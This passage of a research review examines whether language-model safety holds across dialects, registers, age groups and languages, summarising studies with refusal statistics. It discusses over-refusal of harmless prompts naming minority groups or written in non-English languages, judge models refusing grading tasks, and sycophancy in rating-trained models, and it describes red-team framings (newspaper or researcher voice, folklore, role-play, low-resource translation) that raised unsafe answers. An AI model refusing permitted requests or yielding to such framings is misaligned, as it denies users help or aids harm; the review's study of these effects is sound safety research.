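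The models trained on ratings also flattered and agreed with users more than the other models did, and participants tended to reward this. Researchers testing for protection would instead send each model risky and harmless messages written by members of each group. Members of those groups would judge the replies, and the researchers would count harmful answers and needless refusals separately.

Kirk and colleagues tested whether an AI could stand in for individual raters, an approach that might save money if it also worked for groups. They gave GPT-4o a participant's profile and conversations and asked it to rank the models as that person would. It picked the person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own scores matched their rankings 69% of the time. GPT-4o got the broad order of the models right, but it ranked the model trained on everybody's ratings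 above the personalised one, reversing the small advantage that people had reported. An own-group test would have to detect differences of that size.

### What the crowdworkers' prompts taught

A rater pool can also influence a model through the messages its members write. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the helpful-and-harmless dataset, which Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic in 2022 and other developers had used to train more than 200 models. Crowdworkers had asked the assistant for advice in the helpful part and tried to provoke it in the harmless part. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part, while "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpful part. A model trained on this data could learn that a message naming certain groups is probably an attack.

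To test this, the researchers used three old models that had received no safety training. They trained one copy of each on only the helpful part of the dataset, one on the whole dataset, and one on a filtered version that left out every prompt containing any of 50 words for groups of people. They then inserted each of the 50 words into a set of test prompts about discrimination.

After training on the whole dataset, GPT-2 large refused 92% of the harmless prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% of those with "older". Filtering the training data lowered the refusal rate for almost every word. The figures probably overstate deliberate refusal, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which the models also used when they failed to understand a question.

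Filtering the data reduced refusals of unsafe prompts as well as harmless ones. On a general set of test prompts, GPT-2 large refused 34% of the harmless prompts and 61% of the unsafe ones after training on the whole dataset, compared with 23% and 49% after training on the filtered version. Deleting the messages that named groups evidently removed some useful safety training along with the misleading association.

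Chehbouni and colleagues also read about 4,200 of the replies that crowdworkers had chosen as the less harmful of two. Only 12% were acceptable refusals or explanations. Another 44% were harmless only because the model had not given a sensible answer, and the remaining 44% were harmful but less so than the alternative. More diverse raters could not have fixed this, because they would have had to choose between the same two bad replies.

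A more diverse group of crowdworkers might not have prevented the unequal refusals either. Black or Muslim workers with the same instructions to provoke the assistant might have named their own communities even more often, because they would know more insults to test. The models needed ordinary questions that mentioned these communities, such as a request for a recipe for a Muslim friend's holiday meal, to learn that a mention alone is not a sign of danger.

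## Does safe behaviour hold across dialects and registers?

Most chatbot users never state which group they belong to, but their grammar, spelling and vocabulary may suggest it. The most direct way to test whether this affects how well they are protected is to send a finished model the same requests in several dialects and registers. Most of the evidence on dialect instead comes from tests of the reward models that guide training. For register, a large study in Bengali tested finished models directly.

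### How reward models rank answers in African American English

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 public reward models on texts in White mainstream English and in African American English, which the paper calls African American Language. It started from RewardBench, a common test of reward models in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. Removing the programming questions left 1,843 items, nearly all in White mainstream English. Software then converted every prompt and answer into African American English. Ten rules changed the grammar, for example by leaving out "is" where the dialect allows it, and another ten changed spellings to reflect pronunciation.

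The 17 reward models gave the better answer the higher score in 70% to 89% of pairs written in White mainstream English, depending on the model. When the pairs were converted to African American English, every model did worse, by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

The extra errors included both unsafe answers and needless refusals. When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN, one reward model ranked a refusal above an answer containing a PIN in White mainstream English, but reversed that ranking in African American English. When a user asked where to have a sick dog put down, another model ranked sympathetic advice above a flat refusal in White mainstream English, but ranked the refusal higher in African American English. The researchers picked these examples. The 4-point average isn't a rate of safety errors, because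 it also covers items about helpfulness.

In another test, Mire and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed only the dialect of the answer. All 17 models scored answers in White mainstream English higher, even when the prompt was in African American English. A chatbot trained with these scores would learn to answer in White mainstream English, whatever dialect the user wrote in. This wouldn't make its answers less safe, and some users may prefer it. The researchers cite a study in which speakers of African American English trusted a chatbot that used the dialect less than one that used standard English.

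The same finding exposes a weakness in the accuracy test. If chatbots mostly answer in standard English, a reward model will usually rank two standard English answers to a message in dialect. But the test converted both the messages and the answers into dialect, so part of the 4-point loss may come from answers that a chatbot would rarely write. Converting only the messages would have shown whether the user's dialect changes the ranking.

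The conversion may also have made the texts sound odd. Speakers of the dialect who checked the spelling rules on social media posts rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. A reward model might mark down any awkward text, so Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs written by people, most of them tweets in African American English with rewrites in standard English. Six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the dialect version higher, and two showed no clear preference. With the software's conversions, all 17 had favoured White mainstream English. Reward models don't normally score tweets without a prompt, so this doesn't overturn the first result. But it is unclear how much of the penalty was for the dialect and how much for the conversion.

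### A preference that changes with the topic

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten other reward models on reasoning problems written in both standard American English and African American English. Both versions of each problem were followed by the same correct answer. Yang subtracted the answer's score with the dialect version from its score with the standard one, so a positive gap means the model favoured standard English.

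Eight of the ten models had an average gap too large to be due to chance, but every model favoured standard English on some topics and African American English on others. Across the models, the gap averaged +0.43 for problems about algorithms, +0.04 for mathematics, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. These differences were small compared with the ordinary variation in scores. In the family of reward models from the research institute AI2, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, reversed the preference, from a mean gap of +0.41 for the version built on a base Llama model to −0.19.

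Yang also had the models score single words and word fragments as answers to a request to name the greatest thing ever in one word. Answers found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate". So the models don't simply penalise dialect vocabulary. But the result is only weak evidence that they favour it, because "Calculate" is a poor answer to the question regardless of dialect.

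The gaps in the reasoning test may also have no effect on training, because training depends on how the scores of answers to the same prompt compare, not on their absolute values. Suppose a reward model gives a safe answer 2 points and a harmful one 1 point, which corresponds to a 73% probability that the safe answer is preferred. A dialect prompt that lowered both scores by 0.4 would produce a gap of 0.4 in Yang's test, but the safe answer would still lead by one point, so training would not change. If the dialect prompt instead raised only the harmful answer's score, from 1 to 1.8, a test that scored only the safe answer would show no gap, even though the safe answer's lead would shrink to 0.2 points and its probability to 55%.

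The accuracy test in *Rejected Dialects* is more relevant to training because it compares two answers to the same prompt. It would still miss this second case because it counts only reversed rankings. Researchers could detect such changes by reporting how much higher the better answer scores in each dialect.

The two studies suggest that reward models don't score the same content consistently across the two varieties, and they seem to rank answers slightly less accurately in African American English. But the models have no fixed bias that a developer could measure once and subtract, so each one needs testing on the topics that matter. Yang's problems didn't involve safety, and neither study checked how a chatbot trained with these reward models would answer a risky request.

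Yang also looked at what models learn from each dialect during pretraining. For nine models, Yang calculated the gradient of each text, which is the direction in which training on that text would move the model's parameters. Yang then compared gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when their directions have nothing in common. Versions of the same problem in different dialects had an average similarity of 0.35, while two unrelated problems in standard English had 0.57. Randomly deleting about 15% of the characters from a standard text had almost the same effect as changing the dialect.

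This result is only limited evidence that lessons taught in standard English won't carry over to dialect. The gradients came from predicting every word of the problem, including its spelling, so two texts could look similar just because they share a way of writing. Safety training mainly changes how the model answers, and the right answer may be the same whether the request is in standard English or dialect. A closer test would put the same safe answer after each version of a risky request and compare the gradients from the answer alone.

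Dialect did reduce the quality of the models' answers. Their accuracy on the reasoning problems was about 3.1 points lower in African American English than in standard English, while random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2 points. Unfamiliar-looking text therefore can't fully explain the drop, at least for reasoning.

### Refusals when the instruction is in dialect

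In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested finished models directly, though mostly on harmless requests. They asked two small open models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia articles about gender, race, religion and politics. The instruction itself was in standard English, African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Three further versions were in standard English and began with the user introducing himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked in sales.

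One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, never refused, so the results on refusals come from Gemma 3 12B alone. It refused outright only 38 times in about 13,200 answers. Another 1,705 answers failed to complete the sentence in some other way, for example by asking for the full prompt, and the researchers called these soft refusals. With about 2,200 answers per version, the counts were:

| Version of the instruction | Soft refusals | Approximate rate |
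|---|---|---|
| Standard English, no introduction | 95 | 4% |
| African American English | 116 | 5% |
| Singlish | 16 | 1% |
| Standard English, user introduced as Black | 630 | 29% |

Haq and Saldías describe the low rates of soft refusal for dialect prompts as a "dialect jailbreak" that gets past the model's safety training, but this reading depends on comparing those prompts with versions in which users introduced themselves. Compared with plain standard English, African American English produced slightly more soft refusals, and only Singlish produced clearly fewer. The introductions evidently led to many of the soft refusals, since the White and Singaporean versions had 848 between them. A model that asks for the full prompt may also have misunderstood the request, rather than held back for safety reasons.

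The experiment is some evidence that writing an instruction in African American English doesn't greatly increase over-refusal in one model. It can't show whether the dialect makes harmful answers more likely. Only one line was in dialect, and the text to complete was in standard English, so a user who wrote a whole message in dialect might get a different result.

### Teenagers who write in slang

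Very little research isolates the effect of teenage slang on refusals or crisis support. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of children, teenagers and AI. For most of the risks in those studies, researchers had only proposed protections. They had built few of them and evaluated even fewer, often by measuring technical performance rather than whether young people came to less harm.

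*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of chatbots' replies to teenagers. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about matters such as suicidal thoughts, medication and emotional dependence on a chatbot. A language model then played users aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. It was told to write short, casual messages with everyday words and teenage shorthand. Another model judged the replies against 22 safety criteria.

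The chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria that applied, but 24.9% when developers' instructions told them that the user was a teenager and explained how to respond safely. These figures count a criterion as failed if the chatbot failed it in any version of a scenario, so the rate in individual conversations was lower. The instructions greatly reduced emotional dependence, but with or without the instructions, the chatbots missed indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the relevant cases.

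Every simulated teenager wrote casually, so the study can't show whether the texting style caused these failures. The chatbots might have missed the same signs in a carefully written letter. Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some chatbots wrote before replying. When a teenager's opening message contained a warning sign, the reasoning treated it as a safety concern in 69% of cases, mentioned it without connecting it to a risk in 30%, and left it out in only 1%. The chatbots seem to have read the messages well enough and still overlooked the danger, which suggests that unfamiliar wording was not the main problem.

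Real slang may be harder for models than the slang in these messages. A language model wrote the messages, and although clinicians judged a sample realistic, no teenagers checked them. Slang also changes quickly. *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) compared how well 24 children aged 11 to 14, parents, professional moderators and four AI models understood 100 expressions from social media, games and videos. Some, such as "let him cook", can either encourage or mock somebody. The paper found significant gaps in the models' comprehension, but those models are now out of date. The test was also about spotting harassment between users, and a model that misses an insult might still respond well to a teenager asking it for help.

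Longer conversations can cause failures too. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that chatbots often responded appropriately to a single clear message about mental health but did much worse in long conversations like the ones teenagers have with them. Someone who compared a short formal question with a long, slangy chat could easily mistake the effect of length for an effect of slang.

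One small test did focus on slang. *The Slang Gap* (Montes Delijorge, 2026) describes how Alice, a company that sells safety testing, tested three unnamed chatbots across eight areas of risk. All three missed the prompt that hinted at child exploitation. The test used few prompts and included no plain English versions for comparison, so it can't show whether slang caused the failures.

The design of *SAFE-Teen* could be adapted to test whether the way a teenager writes affects a chatbot's replies. *SAFE-Teen* copied conversations at a chosen point and gave each copy a different reply from the teenager, such as accepting the chatbot's refusal or continuing to push. Without the extra instructions, pushing raised failures on mental health diagnosis, medication advice and help with substance misuse by about 10 to 12 points. Researchers could instead rewrite the teenager's messages in each copy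 in slang, ordinary texting style or standard English, with real teenagers checking the slang, so that any difference in the chatbot's replies would be due to the writing.

### Formal and colloquial Bengali

In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) found that people who write informally in Bengali are better protected than those who write formally, the opposite of what one would expect if models mostly learn safe behaviour from well-written messages. Their test set, BanglaSafe, has 879 harmful prompts in 17 categories, such as drug dealing, acid attacks, mobile-payment fraud and self-harm. Each category covers something that is illegal in Bangladesh or widely considered harmful there. A native speaker wrote 309 prompts, and Claude Opus 4.7 generated the other 570, which native speakers then checked line by line.

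The prompts came in five styles. Two were in English, one made up of direct requests and the other of requests written in the voice of a researcher at an institution. The other three used the Bengali of newspaper reports, the Bengali of official documents, and the colloquial Bengali mixed with English that young Bangladeshis use in text messages. Sending all 879 prompts to 18 models produced 15,822 answers.

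Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the answers into four classes. Two of these, refusals and discussions limited to law and policy, counted as safe. Answers that named methods or sources without full practical detail were partly unsafe, and answers with details that somebody could act on, such as doses or steps, were harmful.

| Style of the prompts | Unsafe or partly unsafe | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|
| English, direct | 50.4% | 18.7% |
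| English, researcher's voice | 53.4% | 20.8% |
| Bengali, newspaper | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Bengali, official | 55.7% | 14.0% |
| Bengali, colloquial with English | 45.8% | 7.7% |
| All prompts | 53.6% | 14.7% |

Prompts in newspaper Bengali led to unsafe or partly unsafe answers 17.5 percentage points more often than prompts in colloquial Bengali. The gap was 17.0 points when Islam and colleagues compared only matched prompts about the same act. Partly unsafe answers account for about two-thirds of the gap. But harmful answers were also more common in newspaper Bengali, at 13.5% compared with 7.7%, so counting only those answers doesn't support the original expectation either.

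The share of all prompts that drew unsafe or partly unsafe answers ranged from 3.9% for Llama 3.2 3B to 89.5% for Mistral Medium 3, and from 0.3% to 45.7% across models on the stricter measure. A low rate isn't always a sign of good safety training, since Llama 3.2 3B refused about 90% of the prompts and probably handled Bengali poorly. The test used smaller models from the leading American developers, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, rather than their strongest, so the average is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

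Of the 18 models, 17 gave more unsafe or partly unsafe answers with newspaper Bengali than with colloquial Bengali, but the size of the gap varied widely. For Qwen3-30B, the rate was 83.3% with newspaper Bengali and 48.4% with colloquial Bengali. The rates were 37.9% and 14.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the safer models overall, and 32.8% and 29.5% for Grok 4.3. The exception was a very small model that gave few unsafe answers in either register.

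A lower rate of unsafe answers doesn't necessarily mean that people who write colloquially are better served. Most of the prompts asked for help with harming someone else, so a refusal mainly protected a possible victim rather than the user. Self-harm prompts are the clearest exception. Of the answers to them, 40.9% were unsafe or partly unsafe, the lowest share of any category, but 25.9% were harmful, the highest share. These figures combine all five styles, so they don't show whether a person in crisis would be safer writing formally or casually.

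BanglaSafe also has no harmless prompts for comparison, so it can't show whether models refuse colloquial Bengali more often whatever the user wants. If they do, a young person asking an innocent question about medicines in colloquial Bengali would get more needless refusals, and the difference between the registers would reflect over-refusal of colloquial writers as well as under-protection when people write formally.

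### Register or purpose?

The prompts also differed in the reason they gave for asking. The newspaper prompts presented the request as part of an investigative report, while the colloquial ones presented it as a plea for help from a friend or in a personal emergency. Islam and colleagues describe the comparison as isolating the effect of register, but a model might have been responding to the stated purpose. A request to explain how a fraud works sounds more legitimate from a reporter than from someone who seems to want to commit it.

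The answers suggest that purpose mattered. One researcher read 200 unsafe or partly unsafe answers to newspaper prompts and found that 194 were written as newspaper articles, often with an invented byline and section headings. The sample came from the models and categories with the highest rates, so it isn't typical of all the answers. Still, formal grammar alone probably wouldn't lead a model to invent a byline.

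The official Bengali prompts were also formal, but were written as if by officers preparing case files. Their unsafe rate of 55.7% lay between the other two, which is some evidence that the type of document or its purpose matters even when the writing is formal. In English, stating a purpose by adding a researcher's voice raised the unsafe rate by only about 3 points on average, but the effect on individual models was sometimes much larger. The rate rose from 57.8% to 97.0% for GPT-4.1 mini and fell from 89.0% to 44.2% for Gemma 3 12B.

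The English words mixed into the colloquial prompts don't seem to explain why those prompts got fewer unsafe answers. They might have helped models recognise danger, since so much safety training is in English, but the official prompts contained even more English and got more unsafe answers. Among the official prompts, those with more English also tended to get unsafe answers more often.

To separate register from purpose, researchers would need to test both news requests and personal pleas in formal and colloquial Bengali. If formal pleas got as few unsafe answers as colloquial ones, purpose would explain the gap. The existing result is still informative about ordinary use, because people tend to write news reports formally and ask friends for help casually. But a developer needs to know the cause, because adding formal Bengali to the training data might do little good if the model gives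 unsafe answers because users claim to be writing an article.

### How reliable are the labels?

Two native speakers independently labelled 300 of the answers and often disagreed about which were unsafe. Their chance-corrected agreement on whether an answer was safe was 0.586, which would mean about 21 disagreements in 100 answers if chance alone would produce 50. Their agreement fell to 0.286 when they chose among all four classes. On whether an answer was safe, Claude agreed with the two speakers about as well as they agreed with each other, scoring 0.666 with one and 0.557 with the other.

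Random labelling errors would tend to make the difference between registers look smaller, but a systematic error could make it look larger. One possible source of systematic error is the rule that an answer written as an article counts as partly unsafe, rather than as a discussion of policy, if it names tactics or sources. Newspaper prompts produced many such articles. Someone who regards describing a known fraud as ordinary journalism would count fewer answers as unsafe, especially among the answers to newspaper prompts.

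The researchers also had a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, label every answer. It labelled 50.0% unsafe or partly unsafe, compared with Claude's 53.6%, and ranked the 18 models in almost the same order. The overall results are therefore unlikely to depend on Claude's peculiarities, although both models followed the same labelling rules. Colloquial Bengali also has the lower rate of harmful answers, a measure that depends less on how one regards journalism.

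Prompts that people wrote got unsafe or partly unsafe answers less often than prompts that Claude generated (47.6% against 56.9%). The rate for real users could therefore be lower than the headline figure, even if the difference between registers is real.

### Filters and missing vocabulary

Developers can also run a separate safety classifier that screens messages before they reach the chatbot. Islam and colleagues tested two of these on their prompts, and both flagged fewer of the informal ones. Llama Guard 4 flagged 96.6% of the newspaper prompts and 88.9% of the colloquial ones, while GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged 90.1% and 82.5%. Some of the difference may again come from purpose, since a plea for help can look less threatening than a request for the details of a crime. Even so, a product with such a filter could give different results from the chatbot alone, because the filter would miss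 more of the colloquial prompts and the chatbot would refuse more of those that reached it.

The researchers then looked for Bangladeshi harms in 12 public English safety datasets, which contain 80,587 different prompts. They searched for 20 terms with a particular meaning in Bangladesh, such as local names for drugs and for informal money-transfer networks. The only match was a single use of "dowry", which had no connection to Bangladesh. By contrast, "methamphetamine" appeared 290 times and "money laundering" 177 times. Bangladesh was mentioned twice and India 85 times.

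Two of the datasets, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, contain human preferences for training and supply about 65% of the prompts. Most of the others are tests. Developers also have private data, which could cover Bangladesh better. But the count shows that somebody relying on these public datasets would have almost no examples of the harms in BanglaSafe under their local names. This shortage can't explain why formal and colloquial requests fared differently, because both used the same local terms.

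## Does safe behaviour hold across languages?

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) cites earlier work in which translating harmful requests into languages with little training data made GPT-4 and other leading models of the time much more likely to comply. A question in English slang shares many words with safety examples in formal English, but a question in Yoruba about whether a beer is safe with sleeping pills shares almost none. Safety training could still carry over to the Yoruba question, since a model that handles many languages may recognise the same danger in each.

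A model can also fail these users by refusing harmless questions or answering them badly. It is hard to tell whether safety training causes the bad answers, because models write some languages poorly anyway.

### What safety training costs in each language

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared the released version of a model with a close approximation of it without safety training, separately in each language. A model that writes poor Thai should do so in both versions, so most of the difference in ability between languages should cancel out.

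The test questions were harmless but looked dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Yoon and colleagues took 300 of them from three existing collections and had GPT-4o translate them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Both versions of four open models (Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Qwen3) answered every question. GPT-5-mini then judged which of the two answers was more helpful, comparing each pair twice with the order swapped.

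The Safety Cost for a language L is the probability that the judge prefers the twin's answer:

Cost(L) = P(twin preferred to safety-trained model | L).

The extra cost of using a language other than English is Cost(L) − Cost(English).

Suppose the judge compares 100 pairs of answers in Thai. It prefers the twin's answer in 35 pairs and the safety-trained model's in 45, and calls the other 20 ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives the twin a win rate of 45%. If the twin's win rate in English is 30%, safety training puts Thai speakers at a disadvantage of 15 percentage points relative to English speakers. The published scores also account for how clear each win was.

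To measure protection, the researchers sent the models harmful requests in the same languages and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the answers were unsafe. The table gives the results for English and the average for the other five. Its unsafe-answer figures are for the safety-trained versions.

| Model | Safety Cost, English | Safety Cost, other languages | Unsafe answers, English | Unsafe answers, other languages |
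|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | 7.9% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | 6.7% | 7.0% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety consistently carries a larger penalty for people who don't use English. Their figures support this for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. But for Llama 3.3 the average difference from English was close to zero, and for Qwen3 the penalty was about 10 points lower outside English.

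The word "cost" can also mislead, because these results don't show that safety training made Gemma less helpful to Thai speakers. A figure of 50% would mean the two versions were equally helpful, and Gemma's figures were well below that in every language. The judge therefore preferred the safety-trained Gemma even in Thai, though by a smaller margin than in English. The twin is only an approximation, and it did somewhat worse than the original on general tests of ability, which may explain why it lost so often. The differences between languages are more informative than the figure for any one language.

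Differences in answer length account for part of that result. In English, Gemma's twin typically wrote answers about 30% shorter than the original's, but in the other languages their answers were of similar length. When the researchers kept only pairs of similar length, Gemma's extra loss fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to 8.0. On 300 ordinary questions that didn't look dangerous, the extra loss almost vanished for Qwen2.5 and fell to 6.2 points for Gemma, so most of it seems to come from questions on sensitive subjects.

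### Protection and helpfulness can fail separately

In some languages, safety training seems to protect users less and also have greater downsides for them, which Yoon and colleagues call a double penalty. They measure protection by how much safety training reduces unsafe answers. By that measure, nine of the 20 combinations of model and language had both problems, but some of the differences were tiny.

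Llama 3.3 is one of the clearer cases of a model responding less safely in Arabic than in English. The percentages fit a test of 315 harmful requests, with 48 unsafe answers in Arabic and 25 in English. The model's Safety Cost was also 4.6 points higher in Arabic. Gemma had a much larger gap in Safety Cost, 20.1 points higher in Vietnamese than in English, but a smaller gap in unsafe answers, with 26 in Vietnamese and 17 in English.

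Refusing few harmless questions in a language can be a bad sign if safety training has failed to take effect there, because the model then answers sensitive questions whether or not they are harmless. Yoon and colleagues explain Qwen3's results this way. Their explanation fits Korean reasonably well, since the model gave 32 unsafe answers in Korean and 21 in English. It fits Chinese poorly, because Qwen3 gave only 11 unsafe answers in that language.

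Safety training can protect users of two languages about equally but have worse side effects in one of them. It reduced Gemma's unsafe answers by 77.5 points in Chinese and 78.4 in English, but its unwanted effect on harmless requests was 16.1 points larger in Chinese. A developer who tested only harmful requests would miss this difference.

On average, Llama 3.3 had the largest gap in protection but almost no extra cost, while Gemma had the largest extra cost but protected users nearly evenly. Measuring one problem evidently does little to predict the other.

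### Answers that are worse without being refusals

Needless refusals explain much of the extra penalty on the hardest questions. Out of 100 harmless questions that closely resembled harmful ones, Gemma refused 22 in English, 33 in Korean and 53 in Vietnamese, while its counterpart refused none.

On easier questions, refusals explain much less of the gap between languages. In one set of 100, Gemma refused one question in English and six in Korean, but its Safety Cost was 7.5% in English and 33.0% in Korean. The five additional refusals could account for at most about five points of the 25.5-point gap, so the rest must come from pairs in which the model answered.

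For cases where both versions answered, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the judge's reasons for preferring one answer. The most common reasons were that the preferred answer gave more usable steps or examples, or covered more of the subject, followed by accuracy and clear organisation. Counting refusals would miss these differences between answers. The mix of reasons was similar across languages.

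The judge's instructions probably affected these results. The judge had to prefer answers that gave more of what the user had asked for and ignore whether an answer followed a policy, so it may have given little credit for useful caution.

Several checks support the judge within those limits. Judging with a stronger model, GPT-5.2, gave nearly the same gaps between languages, and translating the answers back into English before judging them hardly changed the averages. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese also compared about 100 pairs, but nobody did this for Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai. When both the speaker and the judge picked a winner, they agreed 88–93% of the time.

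Korean and Chinese speakers also rated a sample of the translated questions highly for accuracy. But even an accurate translation of an English question may not be what a Korean speaker would ask, or how they would ask it.

### Teaching safety only in English

Yoon and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, so that they didn't have to approximate a model without safety training. Both copies learned from the same 60,000 instructions, spread evenly over the six languages. The researchers added another 20,000 ordinary instructions in those languages to one copy's training data, and 20,000 safety examples, all in English, to the other's.

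The resulting Safety Cost was 57.9% in English, but 43.8% in Vietnamese, 41.5% in Chinese, 41.4% in Arabic and 39.5% in Thai. The researchers left out Korean because these small models often wrote it incoherently.

The pattern resembles that of the released Qwen3, which is some reassurance about the approximated twin. But Gemma and Qwen2.5 show the opposite pattern, so this result doesn't confirm the claim that people are worse off outside English. No similar experiment exists for those two families.

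The experiment is more useful as evidence about the language of training data. Safety examples in English made answers to sensitive questions less helpful mainly in English. The model may have learned to be cautious in English without fully applying that caution to other languages. If so, people writing in Thai would avoid needless refusals but might also lose protection. The published results for these two copies don't include harmful requests, so they can't show whether protection is lost.

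The figures below 50% suggest that something besides caution affected the results. In Thai, the copy with safety training was more helpful than the one without it, even though it had seen less Thai. One possible explanation is that the safety examples were better written than the instructions they replaced and taught the model to give fuller answers in every language. Training a third copy on 20,000 ordinary English examples of similar quality would help separate the effect of better examples from that of caution.

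### West African languages

The languages in that study all have a good deal of text online. Many African languages have far less. Faruna tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model since superseded, in January 2026 with 14 harmful requests in English and 14 in each of four languages spoken in Nigeria. The approximate refusal rates were:

| Language | Refused |
|---|---|
| English | 90% |
| Yoruba | 55% |
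| Igbo | 50% |
| Hausa | 40% |
| Igala | 35% |

With 14 requests, these rates correspond to about 13 refusals in English and five to eight in each of the other languages. The drop from English to Igala is too large for chance to explain, but the ranking of the four Nigerian languages could easily change with a few more requests.

The requests also differed in framing. The English ones were blunt, such as one asking how to kill someone without being caught. The others presented the same aim as folklore, history or a role for the model to play, using figures familiar in each culture. Faruna wanted requests that a native speaker might write and considered language the main cause of the drop, but a story about a king's poisoner might get past the model in English too. Sending the same stories in English would show how much of the drop came from language. The Bengali tests of register had a similar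 problem.

The method of counting refusals adds another uncertainty. A program searched the answers for English phrases such as "I cannot" and counted very short answers as refusals. A longer refusal written entirely in Yoruba would therefore count as compliance, as would a long, meaningless reply. Faruna describes four answers that gave harmful help, one in each Nigerian language, so at least some of the failures were real, but their true rate is unclear.

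### When failing to understand looks like safety

In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built a larger test set, with about 2,000 prompts in each of ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. They had a language model invent situations specific to each country, such as a fake charity appeal for refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. For each situation, the model wrote two harmless and two harmful requests in English. Native speakers labelled the requests and corrected machine translations of them into their own languages.

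Because the English and African-language versions contain the same request about the same situation, this design comes much closer than Faruna's to isolating the effect of language. But it still starts from English text written by a model, so it may miss local ways of asking for something dangerous.

The researchers found that models often failed to help with harmful requests because their replies were garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. This "incidental non-assistance", as the researchers call it, can make a model look safer in a language it handles badly.

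Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Twi:

| Response | English | Twi |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 85 | 30 |
| Gives harmful help | 15 | 10 |
| Writes something unusable | 0 | 60 |

The model gave harmful help in 10% of all its replies in Twi and 15% in English. Among usable replies, the rates were 25% in Twi and 15% in English. If the model's Twi improved until every reply was usable, and the same share of usable replies were harmful, its rate of harmful help in Twi would rise from 10% to 25%. A developer relying on the rate across all replies would not expect this increase.

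Testing with harmless requests can reveal the problem, because a model that writes nonsense in reply to 60% of harmful requests will probably do the same for many harmless ones. Nonsense also doesn't protect the user with the beer and the sleeping pills, who needs a warning they can understand.

Azime and colleagues therefore gave no credit for safety when a model avoided harm only by failing to answer properly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored replies to both harmful and harmless requests from 0 to 100 for how well they handled safety, and separately for the quality of the language. Some of the results were:

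| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The gap in safety was only about 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 44 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model. Poor protection in these ten languages can evidently be avoided. But people who use small open models, perhaps because they are cheap or run on modest computers, may be much less protected than people who use the best commercial ones.

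Llama's language score was so low that many of the failures behind its safety score of 32 were probably unusable replies, so it probably gave harmful help with fewer than 68% of the requests. The safety score is a fair measure of whether users get a suitable answer, but a poor estimate of how often the model helps someone do harm.

GPT-5.6 Luna also had a judge from its own model family, which might have favoured its style. Human reviewers checked samples of the judge's classifications in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba and agreed with 87–96% of them. The reviewers approved or rejected labels the judge had already chosen, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch.

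The researchers chose this judge partly because other models often refused the task. With harmful prompts, Gemini 3.8 Flash returned no judgment, or a filter blocked it, in 5% of cases in English and 36% in the African languages. Claude Fable 5 had the same problem even with some harmless prompts, in 3.4% of cases in English and 10.8% in the African languages. This suggests that needless refusals may be more common in African languages, even in an advanced model, although judging an answer is an unusual task and the English and African samples weren't identical.

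Separate safety filters also made both kinds of error. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts in the African languages, while other specialised filters more often flagged harmless ones. Adding a filter could therefore worsen under-protection or over-refusal, depending on the filter.

### Developers' own tests

Anthropic's tests show much smaller differences, but in more widely supported languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, gives separate results for seven languages. The company sent the model clearly harmful requests and harmless ones on sensitive subjects:

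| Language | Harmful requests answered safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.11% | 0.37% |
| Arabic | 99.87% | 1.09% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 99.64% | 0.56% |
| French | 99.72% | 0.54% |
| Korean | 99.72% | 0.82% |
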